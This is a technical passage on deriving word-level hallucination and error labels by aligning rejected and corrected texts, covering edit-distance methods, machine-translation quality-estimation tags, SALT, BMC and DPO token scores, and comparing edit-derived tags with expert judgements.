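- Accepted response: "A tall woman rides past three red cars near the shop."

Ignoring capitals and full stops, and counting shifted words as kept, the three methods give these results:

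| Method | Edits | Words marked | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TER | 3 (one shift, two substitutions) | man, two | 2 of 2 |
| Levenshtein | 8 | near, the, shop, man, two | 2 of 5 |
| SequenceMatcher | 16 | a, tall, man, rides, past, two, red, cars | 2 of 8 |

SequenceMatcher matches "near the shop" first because, at three words, it is the longest run the two responses share. The rest of the rejected response comes after this match and the rest of the accepted response comes before it, so nothing else can match. Necas (2002) reported the same behaviour to Python's developers with the strings "axfot" and "aoftax". SequenceMatcher matches "ax" in both, so it inserts four letters and deletes three to turn the first string into the second, although four edits are enough. Labels for "axfot" based on SequenceMatcher's edits would mark "f", "o" and "t", while labels based on a minimal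 set of edits would mark "x" and "o". The developers replied that the class does not try to find minimal edits, and left it unchanged.

SequenceMatcher has two other properties that can change labels without warning. By default, when a sequence has at least 200 items, it treats any item that makes up more than about 1% of the sequence as junk. Common words such as "the" can then match only next to a match on a rarer word, so a "the" between two changed words is marked even if both texts contain it. Setting *autojunk* to False turns this off. The result can also depend on which text comes first. According to Python's documentation, the similarity score for "tide" and "diet" is 0.25 in one order (one matching letter) and 0.5 in the other (two). Levenshtein distance is the same in either order.

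Allowing moves can hide an error. Suppose the rejected response is "In 1998 the band announced it would split" and the correct version is "The band announced it would split in 1998". 1998 is the year of the split, not the announcement. Levenshtein alignment marks "In 1998", but a labeller that treats moved words as kept marks nothing.

On the bicycle pair, all three methods mark the same three words, and they should rarely differ on corrections made in place. The choice of method matters more when a model has rewritten the response. If moved text is rare, Levenshtein alignment is probably the safest default because its only hidden choice is how to break ties.

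### The OK and BAD tags of machine translation

Machine-translation researchers use a fixed version of this procedure in quality estimation, which means judging a translation without a reference to compare it with. Their corrected texts are post-edits, machine translations that a person has repaired. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *MLQE-PE*, published post-edits for eleven language pairs, with up to 10,000 translations for each. They compared each translation with its post-edit using Tercom, a program that computes TER, and applied two rules:

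- A word that the translator kept gets the tag OK, and a word that the translator deleted or replaced gets BAD.
- Each gap between two words, and the gaps before the first word and after the last, gets BAD if the translator inserted something there and OK otherwise.

A translation of $n$ words therefore has $n$ word tags and $n+1$ gap tags. In the bicycle example, "man", "jacket" and "two" would be tagged BAD, as would the last of the 14 gaps, where "near a shop" is missing. One BAD tag covers all three missing words, so gap tags show where words are missing but not how many.

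Kepler, Trénous and colleagues (2019) calculate the edit rate for an English–German sentence in *OpenKiwi*, which presents an open-source toolkit for quality estimation. The translator made four insertions, one deletion and three replacements, and the post-edit has 12 words, so the edit rate is 8/12, or 66.7%. The original translation therefore had nine words, four of which are BAD. Both datasets also tag the source sentence, marking a word BAD if the system left it out or mistranslated it. The equivalent for a summary would be to mark the passage of the article that the summary misrepresents.

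A BAD tag does not record which operation produced it. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (Wei, Utsuro and Nagata, 2022) proposes separate tags for replacement, insertion and deletion, because a translator who sees a BAD source word can't otherwise tell whether to replace its translation or add a missing one. Hallucination labels could keep the same distinction with no extra work, since the operation is already available when the program assigns the label. A developer could then treat deleted words differently from replaced ones if the labels for one group turned out to be less reliable.

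### Repeating the tags does not validate them

The tags depend only on the two texts and the software, so anyone with the post-edits should be able to reproduce them. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026), in *INDICQE-APE*, tested this on a benchmark that combines earlier datasets, mostly for Indian languages. They derived the tags again from the translations and post-edits for 33,119 segments (633,988 tokens) and compared them with the originally released tags. The Matthews correlation was 0.963 and the accuracy was 98.3%. They then used the same method to tag another 40,685 segments that had a post-edit but no released tags.

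This result shows that the rule is repeatable. It does not show that BAD words are wrong translations, because the old and new tags come from the same post-edits by the same rule. If a translator replaced a good word, the word is tagged BAD in both sets, which counts as agreement. Running the labelling program twice on the bicycle pair would give a correlation of 1, but the correlation between its labels and the image is only 0.57. Kanojia and colleagues claim only that the figures validate the derivation. Testing whether BAD words are wrong translations requires people to judge the words without relying on the edits.

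A translator may heavily edit a sentence that raters scored well. Fomicheva and colleagues give the example of a Chinese translation that raters scored at 73 out of 100, in the band for translations that closely preserve the meaning. The translator who corrected it still made as many edits as the corrected sentence has words, mainly to make a literal rendering more fluent.

Agreement fell short of 1 because about 11,000 tokens got different tags. A fixed rule applied to identical inputs would give identical tags, so something in the inputs or software differed. Agreement was lowest for translations into Malayalam (0.898) and Marathi (0.929) and highest for translations into English (0.969 to 0.973). Kanojia and colleagues link this order to how much each language packs into one word. Two careful implementations of one rule can therefore differ noticeably in some languages, even before any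 question of truth arises.

### Choosing the units

Implementations use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into units. Kanojia and colleagues found that a tokeniser made for Indian languages reproduced the released word sequences exactly in 96.0% of cases. Moses, a standard tokeniser in machine translation, did so in only 66.0% of cases, and in 31.3% for Malayalam. A label file is usually a list of zeros and ones, so if the user's tokeniser splits one word more than the labeller's did, every later label is matched to the wrong word. Kanojia and colleagues therefore released the word sequence with each set of tags, but still had to set aside 24 Malayalam segments whose tags and words differed in number.

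Aligning larger units gives coarser labels. Malayalam can express in one word what takes several words in English, so one wrong ending gets the whole word labelled BAD. Word pieces give finer labels, but aligning them can miss errors. Suppose the image shows several scooters, a response mentions a "scooter" and the corrector writes "scooters". If the vocabulary splits the plural into "scooter" and "s", aligning word pieces keeps "scooter" and inserts "s", so nothing in the response is marked. Aligning whole words substitutes "scooters" for "scooter", so "scooter" is marked. Pieces of unrelated words can also match by accident.

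Ding, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021), in *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation*, measured the damage. They aligned translations and post-edits directly as word pieces, converted the tags back to words and found an error of 10% compared with tags made from words. Their remedy uses both alignments:

- If the word is OK, all its pieces are OK.
- If the word is BAD and the piece alignment marked something inside it, the pieces keep the tags from the piece alignment.
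- If the word is BAD but the piece alignment marked nothing inside it, all its pieces become BAD.

In the other direction, a word is tagged BAD if any of its pieces, or any gap between them, is tagged BAD. The tags then always convert back to the original word tags. With these tags, the Matthews correlation of their quality-estimation model showed a small but consistent rise, from 0.551 to 0.562 in one setting and from 0.539 to 0.551 in another.

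Simpler rules give every piece the label of its word, or label only the first piece. The choice affects how much each word counts in training. Kanojia and colleagues found that one widely used vocabulary needed about 1.4 pieces per word for English and 2.55 for Malayalam. If every piece takes the label, a long name in four pieces counts four times as much as the single piece "two", although the wrong number may be the more serious error. Labelling whole words first and then giving every piece its word's label is the easiest method to check. The rules of Ding and colleagues are worth the extra work if training requires labels for the specific part of a word that is wrong.

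### Capitals and punctuation

A computer treats "cars." and "cars" as different strings. If the program splits the bicycle sentences only at spaces, the rejected response ends in "cars." while the accepted one ends in "cars near a shop." The program counts the change from "cars." to "cars" as a substitution and marks a fourth word, which lowers precision from 2/3 to 1/2. Capitals cause the same kind of error when a corrector adds or removes the beginning of a sentence, because "A" no longer matches "a".

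Separating punctuation from words and ignoring capitals prevents most of these errors, but ignoring too many differences can hide real mistakes in the text. Removing all punctuation makes "1.5 metres" and "15 metres" identical, and ignoring capitals makes Turkey, the country, identical to turkey, the bird. Ignoring these differences only during alignment and keeping the original text is safer, because a second check can then cover numbers and names. Some programs could also use a similarity filter to leave variants of a word unmarked, but this introduces other errors.

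### Joining edits into spans

The program joins neighbouring marked words into spans, but an unmarked word between two marked ones can split a single error. Suppose a response dates an event to "May of 1998" and the corrector changes this to "June of 2001". The alignment leaves "of" unmarked, so the program produces two spans, "May" and "1998", whereas an annotator would probably mark the whole date as one error. If the program is allowed to join marked words across a one-word gap, it also marks the whole date as one span.

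Bridging larger gaps is risky. In the bicycle sentence, three correct words separate "man" and "jacket". Bridging them would produce the span "man in a red jacket" and lower word-level precision from 2/3 to 1/3, with no gain in recall. The benefit of joining also depends on the scoring. When the score counts words or characters, bridging adds false positives whenever the annotator left the middle unmarked. If the score is an average over spans, as in the work of CH-Wang and colleagues, splitting one error into two spans also changes how much that error counts.

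When annotators correct text in place, as they did for Yu and colleagues, an editing tool could record where each correction begins and ends. This would remove the need to guess which words the annotator changed, even when several alignments are equally good.

### Insertions, and a method from program repair

When a correction inserts a word, the rejected response has no corresponding word to mark. This is harmless in the bicycle example, since failing to mention a shop is an omission, not a hallucination. But an inserted word can also correct a false statement. If "The man is wearing a helmet" becomes "The man is not wearing a helmet", the program marks nothing, although the original sentence is false.

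The program can handle insertions in three ways. It can ignore them, which misses the helmet. It can add gap tags, as in machine translation, which keeps the information but puts it between words, where most hallucination datasets have no labels. Gaps are also hard to predict, and Wei and colleagues got their best competition scores by tagging every gap as OK. Or it can mark a neighbouring word, which would catch the helmet by marking "wearing", but would also mark "cars" in the bicycle sentence because of the missing shop.

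Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, chose the third option for computer programs, where insertions matter more because a missing line can be the whole fault. Klassert had language models write programs to solve a set of programming problems, then ran tests on the programs. When a program failed, Klassert gave a second model the problem and the faulty program and asked it to change as few tokens as possible. The model had up to four attempts, and Klassert accepted the first repair that passed all the tests. Corrections of ordinary text rarely come with such an independent check on the replacement.

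The labelling then went as follows:

1. Split both programs into tokens with the tokeniser of the model that wrote the faulty one, and record each token's line.
2. Align the tokens with SequenceMatcher, and label the unmatched tokens in the faulty program as incorrect.
3. Ignore whitespace, line breaks and comments, because changing them doesn't affect what the program does.
4. If the repair inserted something, mark the nearest line after the insertion.
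5. Mark a line as incorrect if it contains at least one incorrect token.

The last step deliberately gives up some precision. A programmer looking for a fault needs to know which line it is on, and giving each line a single label often removes small errors in the token alignment. The equivalent for ordinary text, marking whole sentences, would also solve most boundary problems but would not show which words are wrong.

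Klassert checked 100 labelled programs by hand, and the marked lines matched the location of the fault in nearly 90% of them. Most of the mismatches involved insertions that changed the tokens around them, so SequenceMatcher reported a replacement instead. This is encouraging, but it is one person's judgement of a small sample.

A few large rewrites can supply most of the positive labels in a dataset, even when most pairs have small edits. Klassert labelled programs written by two models. For Qwen3-Coder, the marks cover 43% of the tokens in programs known to be faulty, and programs with more than three marked lines contain about 92% of all the incorrect tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures are 18% and about 78%. Some of these programs may have needed a completely different approach, but Klassert notes that the repairing model sometimes renamed variables or restructured code unnecessarily.

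Klassert made a second version of the dataset that excludes programs with more than three marked lines. Its labels are cleaner, but only 1.5% of the tokens in Qwen3-Coder's programs are marked as incorrect, compared with 14% before. Both figures include the correct programs. The same filter would be easy to apply to corrected responses by dropping pairs in which the edits cover more than a set share of the words. It would remove many rewrites, but also the responses with the most hallucinations, because correcting those takes the most edits.

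## When the accepted and rejected responses were written separately

Most preference data consists of independent pairs. As in the bowling example, a direct comparison of such a pair mostly marks sound words. Suppose a museum's notice gives its opening hours as ten o'clock, Tuesday to Sunday, and adds that children get in free. A visitor asks when the museum is open and receives two answers:

- Rejected response: "The museum opens at nine every day except Monday."
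- Accepted response: "The doors open at ten from Tuesday to Sunday, and children get in free."

Only "nine" is wrong in the rejected response, but Levenshtein alignment keeps just "the" and "at" and marks the other seven words, so precision is 1/7. "Every day except Monday" means the same as "from Tuesday to Sunday", but the two phrases have no words in common.

The judge may also have chosen the second answer for its tone, its length or the extra detail about children, without looking at the notice. If the museum did open at nine, the judge could still make that choice, and the program would mark the same seven words even though they were all correct.

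Real pairs are about as far apart. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) sorted 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset by the edit distance between their responses and split them into six equal groups. Language models of varying quality had written the responses. The distance was 0.57 in the most similar group and 0.95 in the least similar, apparently on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for those with nothing in common.

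### Treating a separate text as an edit

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) developed a method called sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT) on real edits, then used it to compare separately written texts directly. In their main experiments, a model turned conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, which doctors and scribes corrected as part of their normal work. The edited notes covered 215 conversations, 70 of which were used for training.

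The editing software did not log keystrokes, so SALT has to align the finished texts. It uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a close relative of the Levenshtein method. Yao and colleagues illustrate it with this pair:

- Model's summary: "patient takes one aspirin daily"
- Edited summary: "patient doesn't want to take aspirin"

The alignment keeps "patient" and "aspirin". In the model's summary, "takes", "one" and "daily" count as changed, and in the edited summary "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" do. SALT then gives each token one of two losses. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $t$, given the conversation and the tokens before it, the losses are

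$$
L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\log p_t, \qquad L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log(1-p_t)
$$

Minimising the likelihood loss makes a token more probable, and minimising the unlikelihood loss makes it less probable. If the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.9, the unlikelihood loss is about 2.3, and at a probability of 0.1 it is about 0.1. SALT applies the unlikelihood loss to words the editor removed or replaced, and the likelihood loss to words the editor kept. According to the paper's text, added words also get the likelihood loss, but the printed formula gives them the unlikelihood loss, which looks like a slip. Each group of tokens has a weight.

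SALT can also learn from insertions, which labels on the rejected text can't capture. When an editor changed "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain", there was nothing to mark in the original, but SALT can still make "Denies" more probable.

On the real edits, SALT did slightly better than ordinary training on the edited summaries. Word overlap with the edited summaries (ROUGE-1) rose from 57.8 to 58.4, and overlap in medical concepts rose from 61.0 to 62.1. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. New summaries contained about 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed, but also about 7% fewer of the words that editors had added. In a separate test with GPT-2, a small language model, SALT reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.394, against 0.379 for the better of two DPO settings. Yao and colleagues suspect that DPO did worse because it penalises the whole rejected summary, most of which the editors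 had kept.

Real edits are scarce, so Yao and colleagues also took summaries that people had written from scratch and treated each one as an edit of the model's summary of the same conversation. They call these imitation edits. In the real edits, 6.17% of the tokens in the human text counted as changed. In the imitation edits, 45.59% did. Two steps of post-processing reduced this:

1. If a changed token in the model's summary stands alone between kept ones, treat it as kept. Yao and colleagues expected lone tokens to be mostly punctuation and plurals, and longer runs to be important errors such as hallucinations.
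2. Discard the pair if more than 60% of the tokens in the model's summary still count as changed.

The share of changed tokens fell to 19.07%, at the cost of 21.38% of the data.

A lower share does not necessarily mean better labels. In the bicycle example, the comparison marked "man", "jacket" and "two", each with unmarked words on both sides. If each word is one token, the first step deletes all three marks, two of which were right. In the museum example, the marked words form runs of two and five, so the first step changes nothing, and the second discards the pair because 78% of its words are marked. The filter therefore removes one-word errors, which are the easiest to locate by comparison, and keeps reworded phrases unless the two responses differ too much overall. Even after filtering, the share of changed tokens is three times as high as in real edits.

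Training on imitation edits helped a little. On conversations the model had not seen, ROUGE-1 was 36.6 with SALT and 36.1 with ordinary training on the human summaries. Overlap in medical concepts was 58.1, the same as before either kind of training. Both scores compare the output with a human summary, so a model can score higher by learning human phrasing, even if few of the penalised words were hallucinated.

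Applying SALT to separately written texts means assuming that the human text is better wherever the two differ. Yao and colleagues are cautious about this assumption even for real edits, because a user may change a summary out of personal preference, and because the alignment may penalise the wrong tokens after complex edits.

### Rewriting one response towards the other

A program can avoid most of the incidental differences by comparing the rejected response with an intermediate text. Jiang and colleagues use this idea in bridging and modelling correlations (BMC), which also forms a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025). TLCR, a method for training token-level rewards, also uses an intermediate rewrite.

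In the bridging step, a language model receives the prompt and both responses. It rewrites the rejected response only where it is worse, with the accepted response as a guide. For the museum question, a good rewrite would be:

- Rewrite: "The museum opens at ten every day except Monday, and children get in free."

Compared with this text, the rejected response has one marked word, "nine". The clause about children is an insertion, so it produces no mark.

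Bridging assumes that the accepted response won because of specific content, and that the rewriter can recognise and transfer it. The marks are hallucination labels only if that content also corrects something false. If the judge preferred a warmer tone, a rewriter that follows its instructions will make the rejected response warmer, and the comparison will mark accurate words as hallucinated. The rewriter may also copy an error from the accepted response.

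Seeing the accepted response improves the rewrites, judging by the models trained on them. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the rewriter, and when it worked without the accepted response, the trained model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 22.4% to 19.8%. They also tried the reverse, making the accepted response worse by editing it towards the rejected one. The model trained on these edits scored 18.9%, perhaps because language models are poor at imitating the subtle errors of a weaker response.

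However, the rewrites were far from minimal. In the four most similar groups of UltraFeedback pairs, bridging reduced the edit distance from 0.57–0.76 to 0.45–0.61. Some of the remaining distance must be insertions, which don't produce false positives, but the rewriter was told to bring over everything that made the accepted response better. A developer who wants labels would need a narrower instruction, such as to change only false statements and use as few words as possible.

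The second half of BMC gives the changed words more weight in DPO. Levenshtein alignment finds the tokens that differ between the rewrite and the rejected response, and each token's term in the DPO sum is then multiplied by

$$
\lambda_t =
\begin{cases}
1 + \min\!\left(\dfrac{1}{p_t},\, \delta\right) & \text{if token } t \text{ differs}\\[2mm]
1 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model being trained currently assigns to the token, and $\delta$ is a cap that worked best at about 3. With that cap, a changed token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.1, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 3. Any changed token with a probability below a third gets the maximum weight of 4.

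In the rewrite, a low probability means that the model has not yet learned the better wording, so that token gets more weight. In the rejected response, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the token where an error begins. Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a faulty span usually has a low probability, while the later ones are more probable because they follow naturally from it. The rule applies even when a token is marked wrongly, so an unusual but accurate word that the rewriter replaced may get four times the normal penalty.

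Jiang and colleagues tested the rewriting and the weights separately and together:

| Training | Question answering, accuracy | Mathematics, accuracy | Instruction following, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 61.3% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Original pairs with token weights | 62.5% | 48.8% | 17.7% |
| Rewritten pairs with ordinary DPO | 63.4% | 49.1% | 20.6% |
| Rewritten pairs with token weights | 65.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

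The length-adjusted win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each answer with a reference model's answer. On Arena-Hard, another instruction-following benchmark, the full method barely improved on DPO (18.1% against 17.6%).

In all three columns, rewriting the pairs helped more than adding the weights. This fits the museum example, since weighting the marked words helps little when most of them are correct. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method also gave answers about a quarter shorter than ordinary DPO did, which suggests that the original pairs had partly taught the model to write longer answers.

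For question answering and mathematics, the accepted response was the reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own attempt, so correctness was the main reason for the preference. In UltraFeedback, correctness may not have been the main reason. These tests also measure the trained model rather than the labels, and a model can improve even if many of the marked words were accurate.

### Comparing claims instead of words

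Another way to ignore differences in wording is to compare what the responses assert. The rejected museum answer makes two claims, that the museum opens at nine and that it is open every day except Monday. The accepted answer says that it opens at ten, that it is open from Tuesday to Sunday, and that children get in free. A model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another could match these claims as follows:

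| Claim in the rejected response | Closest claim in the accepted response | Relation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opens at nine | It opens at ten | Contradiction | Suspect |
| It is open every day except Monday | It is open from Tuesday to Sunday | Same meaning | Supported |

The claim about free entry has no counterpart in the rejected response, so there is nothing to label.

This works better than comparing words, but the result depends on how the program treats a claim that the accepted response never mentions. Suppose the rejected response had added that the museum has a café. The accepted response doesn't mention one, perhaps because there isn't one or because its writer didn't think it relevant. Marking every unmatched claim would penalise the more detailed response. Marking only contradictions is safer, but it lowers recall because it misses invented details that the accepted response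 doesn't mention.

A contradiction also shows only that at least one of the two claims is false. Labelling the rejected claim as false requires assuming that the accepted response won because it was right on that point, or at least that better responses are usually right where the two conflict. If a judge preferred the second answer because it mentioned children, that preference is no evidence about the opening time.

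The labels are also coarse. Only one of the five words in the claim "The museum opens at nine" is wrong, and marking the whole sentence would also include the correct days. To find the exact word, the program would have to compare the two conflicting claims in a second step, preferably after rewriting one in the style of the other. Splitting and matching the claims also requires a model, whose mistakes end up in the labels.

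### Learning the location from preferences alone

Both rewriting and claim comparison need an accepted response for every response they label. A model trained with DPO can score the tokens of a new response on its own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, studied the log-ratio of each token:

$$
c_t = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]
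$$

The score is negative if preference training made the token less probable. If the method works, "nine" in the museum answer should score much lower than the tokens around it.

This method assumes that, over many pairs, judges prefer the accepted responses because they are more accurate, and that no shallow bias distinguishes accepted from rejected responses as consistently as accuracy does. If judges consistently preferred a friendly tone, tokens typical of that tone would get high scores whether or not they were true.

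Even perfect training would not isolate the reward of a single token. Rafailov and colleagues show that for an optimal model

$$
c_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t
$$

where $r_t$ is the token's own reward and $V_t$ is, roughly, the total reward that the model can still expect before it writes token $t$. When the scores are added up over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus a starting value that depends only on the prompt. Preferences between whole responses therefore constrain the total but not how it is divided. Moving a penalty from one token to whatever token comes next would leave every preference unchanged.

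A token's score includes the change in how well the response is likely to turn out, so it should drop at the token that commits the text to an error. An annotator may mark a different word. In the earlier sentence "In 1998 the band announced it would split", the words "In 1998" are fine if the sentence goes on to say that the band split. The score should therefore drop at "announced", but the comparison with the corrected sentence marked "In 1998".

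A program also has to look for tokens that score unusually low, because if it marked every token with a negative score, it would mark many correct words. Wherever training has changed the probabilities of the next token, the average score of the possible tokens, weighted by their probability under the reference model, is negative.

Rafailov and colleagues give an encouraging example. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then deliberately planted two errors at known positions in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary offered from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. Both errors stood out in the token scores, while the scores of the other tokens hardly changed. They call the result qualitative and ask for a larger study. The salary error is also unusually conspicuous, since the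 false figure is more than five times what the applicant had asked for.

In a similar example, however, Jiang and colleagues found that the DPO model gave nearly the same score to every token in both responses. The prompt asked the model to sort five numbers in descending order and give the first number in the sorted list. The DPO model scored some wrong tokens lower, including "13", but missed subtler differences between the responses. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the same kind of model gave the accepted response the higher total score only 72% of the time. If the total scores rank more than a quarter of pairs incorrectly, the individual token scores are unlikely to identify errors reliably.

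The scores may also depend too much on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same pairs with the same loss. One computes its score from the language model's hidden state, and the other uses the total DPO log-ratio. In a controlled test, the accepted answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both models ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the hidden-state model was still always right, but the log-ratio model was right only about 2% of the time, which means it almost always gave the disagreeing answer the higher score.

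Their explanation is that making one word more probable makes its competitors in the same position less probable, and these often include synonyms. Training that favours "bicycle" can therefore lower the score of "bike". The test used only four hand-written answers of each kind, which makes it an extreme case. Log-ratio models trained on UltraFeedback were still less robust to paraphrase and translation, although they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues scored whole responses, but a log-ratio total is the sum of its token scores, so some token scores must have been misleading too.

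Larger units could make the credit easier to learn. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, argue that a single token often has too little meaning of its own to be scored. They score sentence $i$ by how much it changes the reward of the text so far:

$$
s_i = R(\text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } i) - R(\text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } i-1)
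$$

Qiu and colleagues use a weighted sum of these scores as the reward for the whole response. They train the model, including the weights, on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the weights were equal, the differences would cancel and leave an ordinary whole-response reward model. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, their model beat the whole-response version by 2.7% on average. After adjustment for length, language models trained with the sentence scores won 63% of comparisons with models trained on token scores and 51% of comparisons with models trained on whole-response scores.

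Qiu and colleagues also report that token scores learned from preferences showed no strong relation to meaning. This supports the doubts about the log-ratio only weakly, because it rests on one illustrated response and the scores came from a different method, which learns a reward for each token directly and adds the rewards up.

The example also shows a problem with using the sentence scores as hallucination labels. A student asks whether to drop out of college, and the response gives two sentences of advice followed by a complaint that school is often dull. The sentence model scores the complaint lower than the advice, as a preference model should. But the complaint is unhelpful rather than false, so a detector that treated low scores as hallucinations would wrongly label it a hallucination.

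## False positives: sound words marked as hallucinated

Correctors often change words that were right, and an alignment can fail to match words that nobody changed. In both cases the comparison marks a sound word as hallucinated. The usual causes are:

| Cause | Rejected response | Accepted response | Sound words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or paraphrase | The cat sleeps on the sofa. | The cat sleeps on the couch. | sofa |
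| Stylistic polish | The view is really very nice. | The view is superb. | really, very, nice |
| Grammatical knock-on change | A man is walking his dog. | Two women are walking their dog. | is, his |
| Reordering | On Mondays the shop opens late. | The shop opens late on Mondays. | on, Mondays |
| Hedge added to a true claim | The letter proves his guilt. | The letter may prove his guilt. | proves |
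| Alignment artefact | He parked the cars. | He parked the cars outside. | "cars." (the full stop is stuck to the word) |

Words that change only because another word was corrected are the hardest to judge. Both "is" and "his" arguably belong in a minimal span as CH-Wang and colleagues define it, even though "is" adds no false claim and "his" only repeats the error in "man".

The cardiology audit described earlier found that rewriting models hedge sound claims. Such a hedge causes a false positive if it changes the verb, but not if it only inserts "probably".

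### What experts marked in the same translations

The best measurements come from machine translation, where experts have marked errors directly in texts that already had tags derived from edits. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) describe one such dataset, HJQE (Human Judgement on Quality Estimation), in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*. It uses the English–German and English–Chinese translations from MLQE-PE, whose original OK and BAD tags were based on post-edits.

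Eleven expert translators compared English sentences with their machine translations, without seeing the post-edits. They marked words, phrases or whole clauses as BAD if these distorted the meaning or broke the grammar of the target language. They were instructed to ignore minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation. Two translators marked each sentence, and if they disagreed, the sentence went to another pair, and so on until a pair agreed. Another translator then checked a sample of 400 to ensure that accuracy was above 98%.

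| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Words with an edit-derived BAD tag (training set) | 28.2% | 54.3% |
| Words that experts marked BAD (training set) | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| Sentences without an edit-derived BAD tag (of 1,000 in the validation set) | 78 | 5 |
| Sentences in which experts marked nothing (of the same 1,000) | 468 | 499 |

Given these totals, at least 65% of the BAD tags for German and 69% of those for Chinese were false positives by the experts' standard, even if the edit-derived tags covered every word that the experts marked. The comparison marked at least a fifth of the sound words in the German translations and at least 45% of those in the Chinese ones.

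Given the same totals, the Matthews correlation between the two sets of tags can be at most 0.52 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. Both are far below the 0.96 that Kanojia and colleagues got by repeating the tagging, so the procedure is much more repeatable than accurate.

*Rethink about the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (2022), an earlier version of the HJQE paper, indirectly measures how much the edit-derived and expert tags overlap. Yang and colleagues trained one model on each set of tags for Chinese and tested both models on both sets. The model trained on edit-derived tags reached a Matthews correlation of 0.47 on edit-derived tags but only 0.22 on expert tags. The model trained on expert tags reached 0.46 on expert tags and 0.24 on edit-derived tags. The two models therefore learned noticeably different things.

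### Typical conflicts

One translation in HJQE means, roughly, "I am so happy to be asked to speak here". The post-editor moved the words expressing happiness to the end of the sentence, changed "asked" to "invited" and used another word for "speak". The comparison marked the words for "I", "so", "happy", "asked" and "speak", though the experts accepted all five words.

In another sentence, the system wrote the title "Zaporizhian Hetman" in Chinese characters, and the post-editor put it back into Latin letters. The comparison marked the whole title, although the experts considered it well translated. The real error came later, where the system wrote that the man was "bumped" on a hook instead of impaled. The experts marked that whole clause, but the comparison marked only parts of it because some of its words also appeared in the post-edit.

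Yang and colleagues conclude that edit-derived tags break errors into fragments. Their counts support this for Chinese, where the average BAD span in the validation set is 2.9 words long with edit-derived tags and 3.4 with expert tags. In German, the average span is longer with edit-derived tags (2.0 words) than with expert tags (1.7). The German experts mostly marked single words, so joining fragments would help less for German than removing false positives.

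### A smaller gap in a second comparison

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) had annotators mark another part of MLQE-PE for *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. Three annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that explained their rating, unless they considered the translation perfect. A word counted as an error if most of them highlighted it.

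| Share of translated words marked as errors | Estonian–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|
| Tags derived from corrections | 26% | 22% |
| Words highlighted by most annotators | 18% | 13% |

By the same reasoning, at least 31% of the edit-derived tags for Estonian and 41% of those for Romanian were false positives. These minimums are much lower than those for HJQE. The two studies have no language pair in common, so the difference could come from the languages, the post-editors or the guidelines.

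In one of the Romanian examples, the comparison marked every word:

- Machine translation: "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal."
- Post-edit: "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians."

Most annotators highlighted only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal", so just three of the ten marks were right. Fomicheva and colleagues explain that the tagging software did not allow moves. If it had moved "on 20 August" to the front, it would have marked "started", "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal", and three of the four marks would have been right. The rule for ties added more false positives, because an alignment that keeps "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing" takes 12 single-word edits, the same number as marking everything. Allowing moves would prevent many false positives of this kind.

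Direct marking is also an imperfect standard. The annotators' word-level agreement (kappa) was 0.45 for Estonian and 0.67 for Romanian, and the majority vote discards any word that only one of the three highlighted. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) points out that annotators who mark words cannot mark missing words or wrong word order. Some edits that look unnecessary may therefore have fixed real faults that the annotators could not mark.

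### Good translations that needed many edits

Ratings of whole sentences show the same conflict. The Chinese translation mentioned earlier scored 73 out of 100 despite an edit rate of 100%. The machine translation and the post-edit state the same facts. The first means "The two people's battle fell into a standstill, finally both were in a coma", and the second means "The two people battled to a standstill and both fell into a coma".

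Fomicheva and colleagues contrast this with a translation that scored only 33 but had an edit rate of 33%. The source sentence describes a man in a cage who enjoys rubbing the rusted bars, and the system translated "bars" as the kind that serve drinks. Even here, the post-editor made unnecessary changes, replacing one Chinese verb for "rub" with another and a Western full stop with a Chinese one. A plain comparison of the two texts therefore marks the verb and the full stop as well as the one wrong word.

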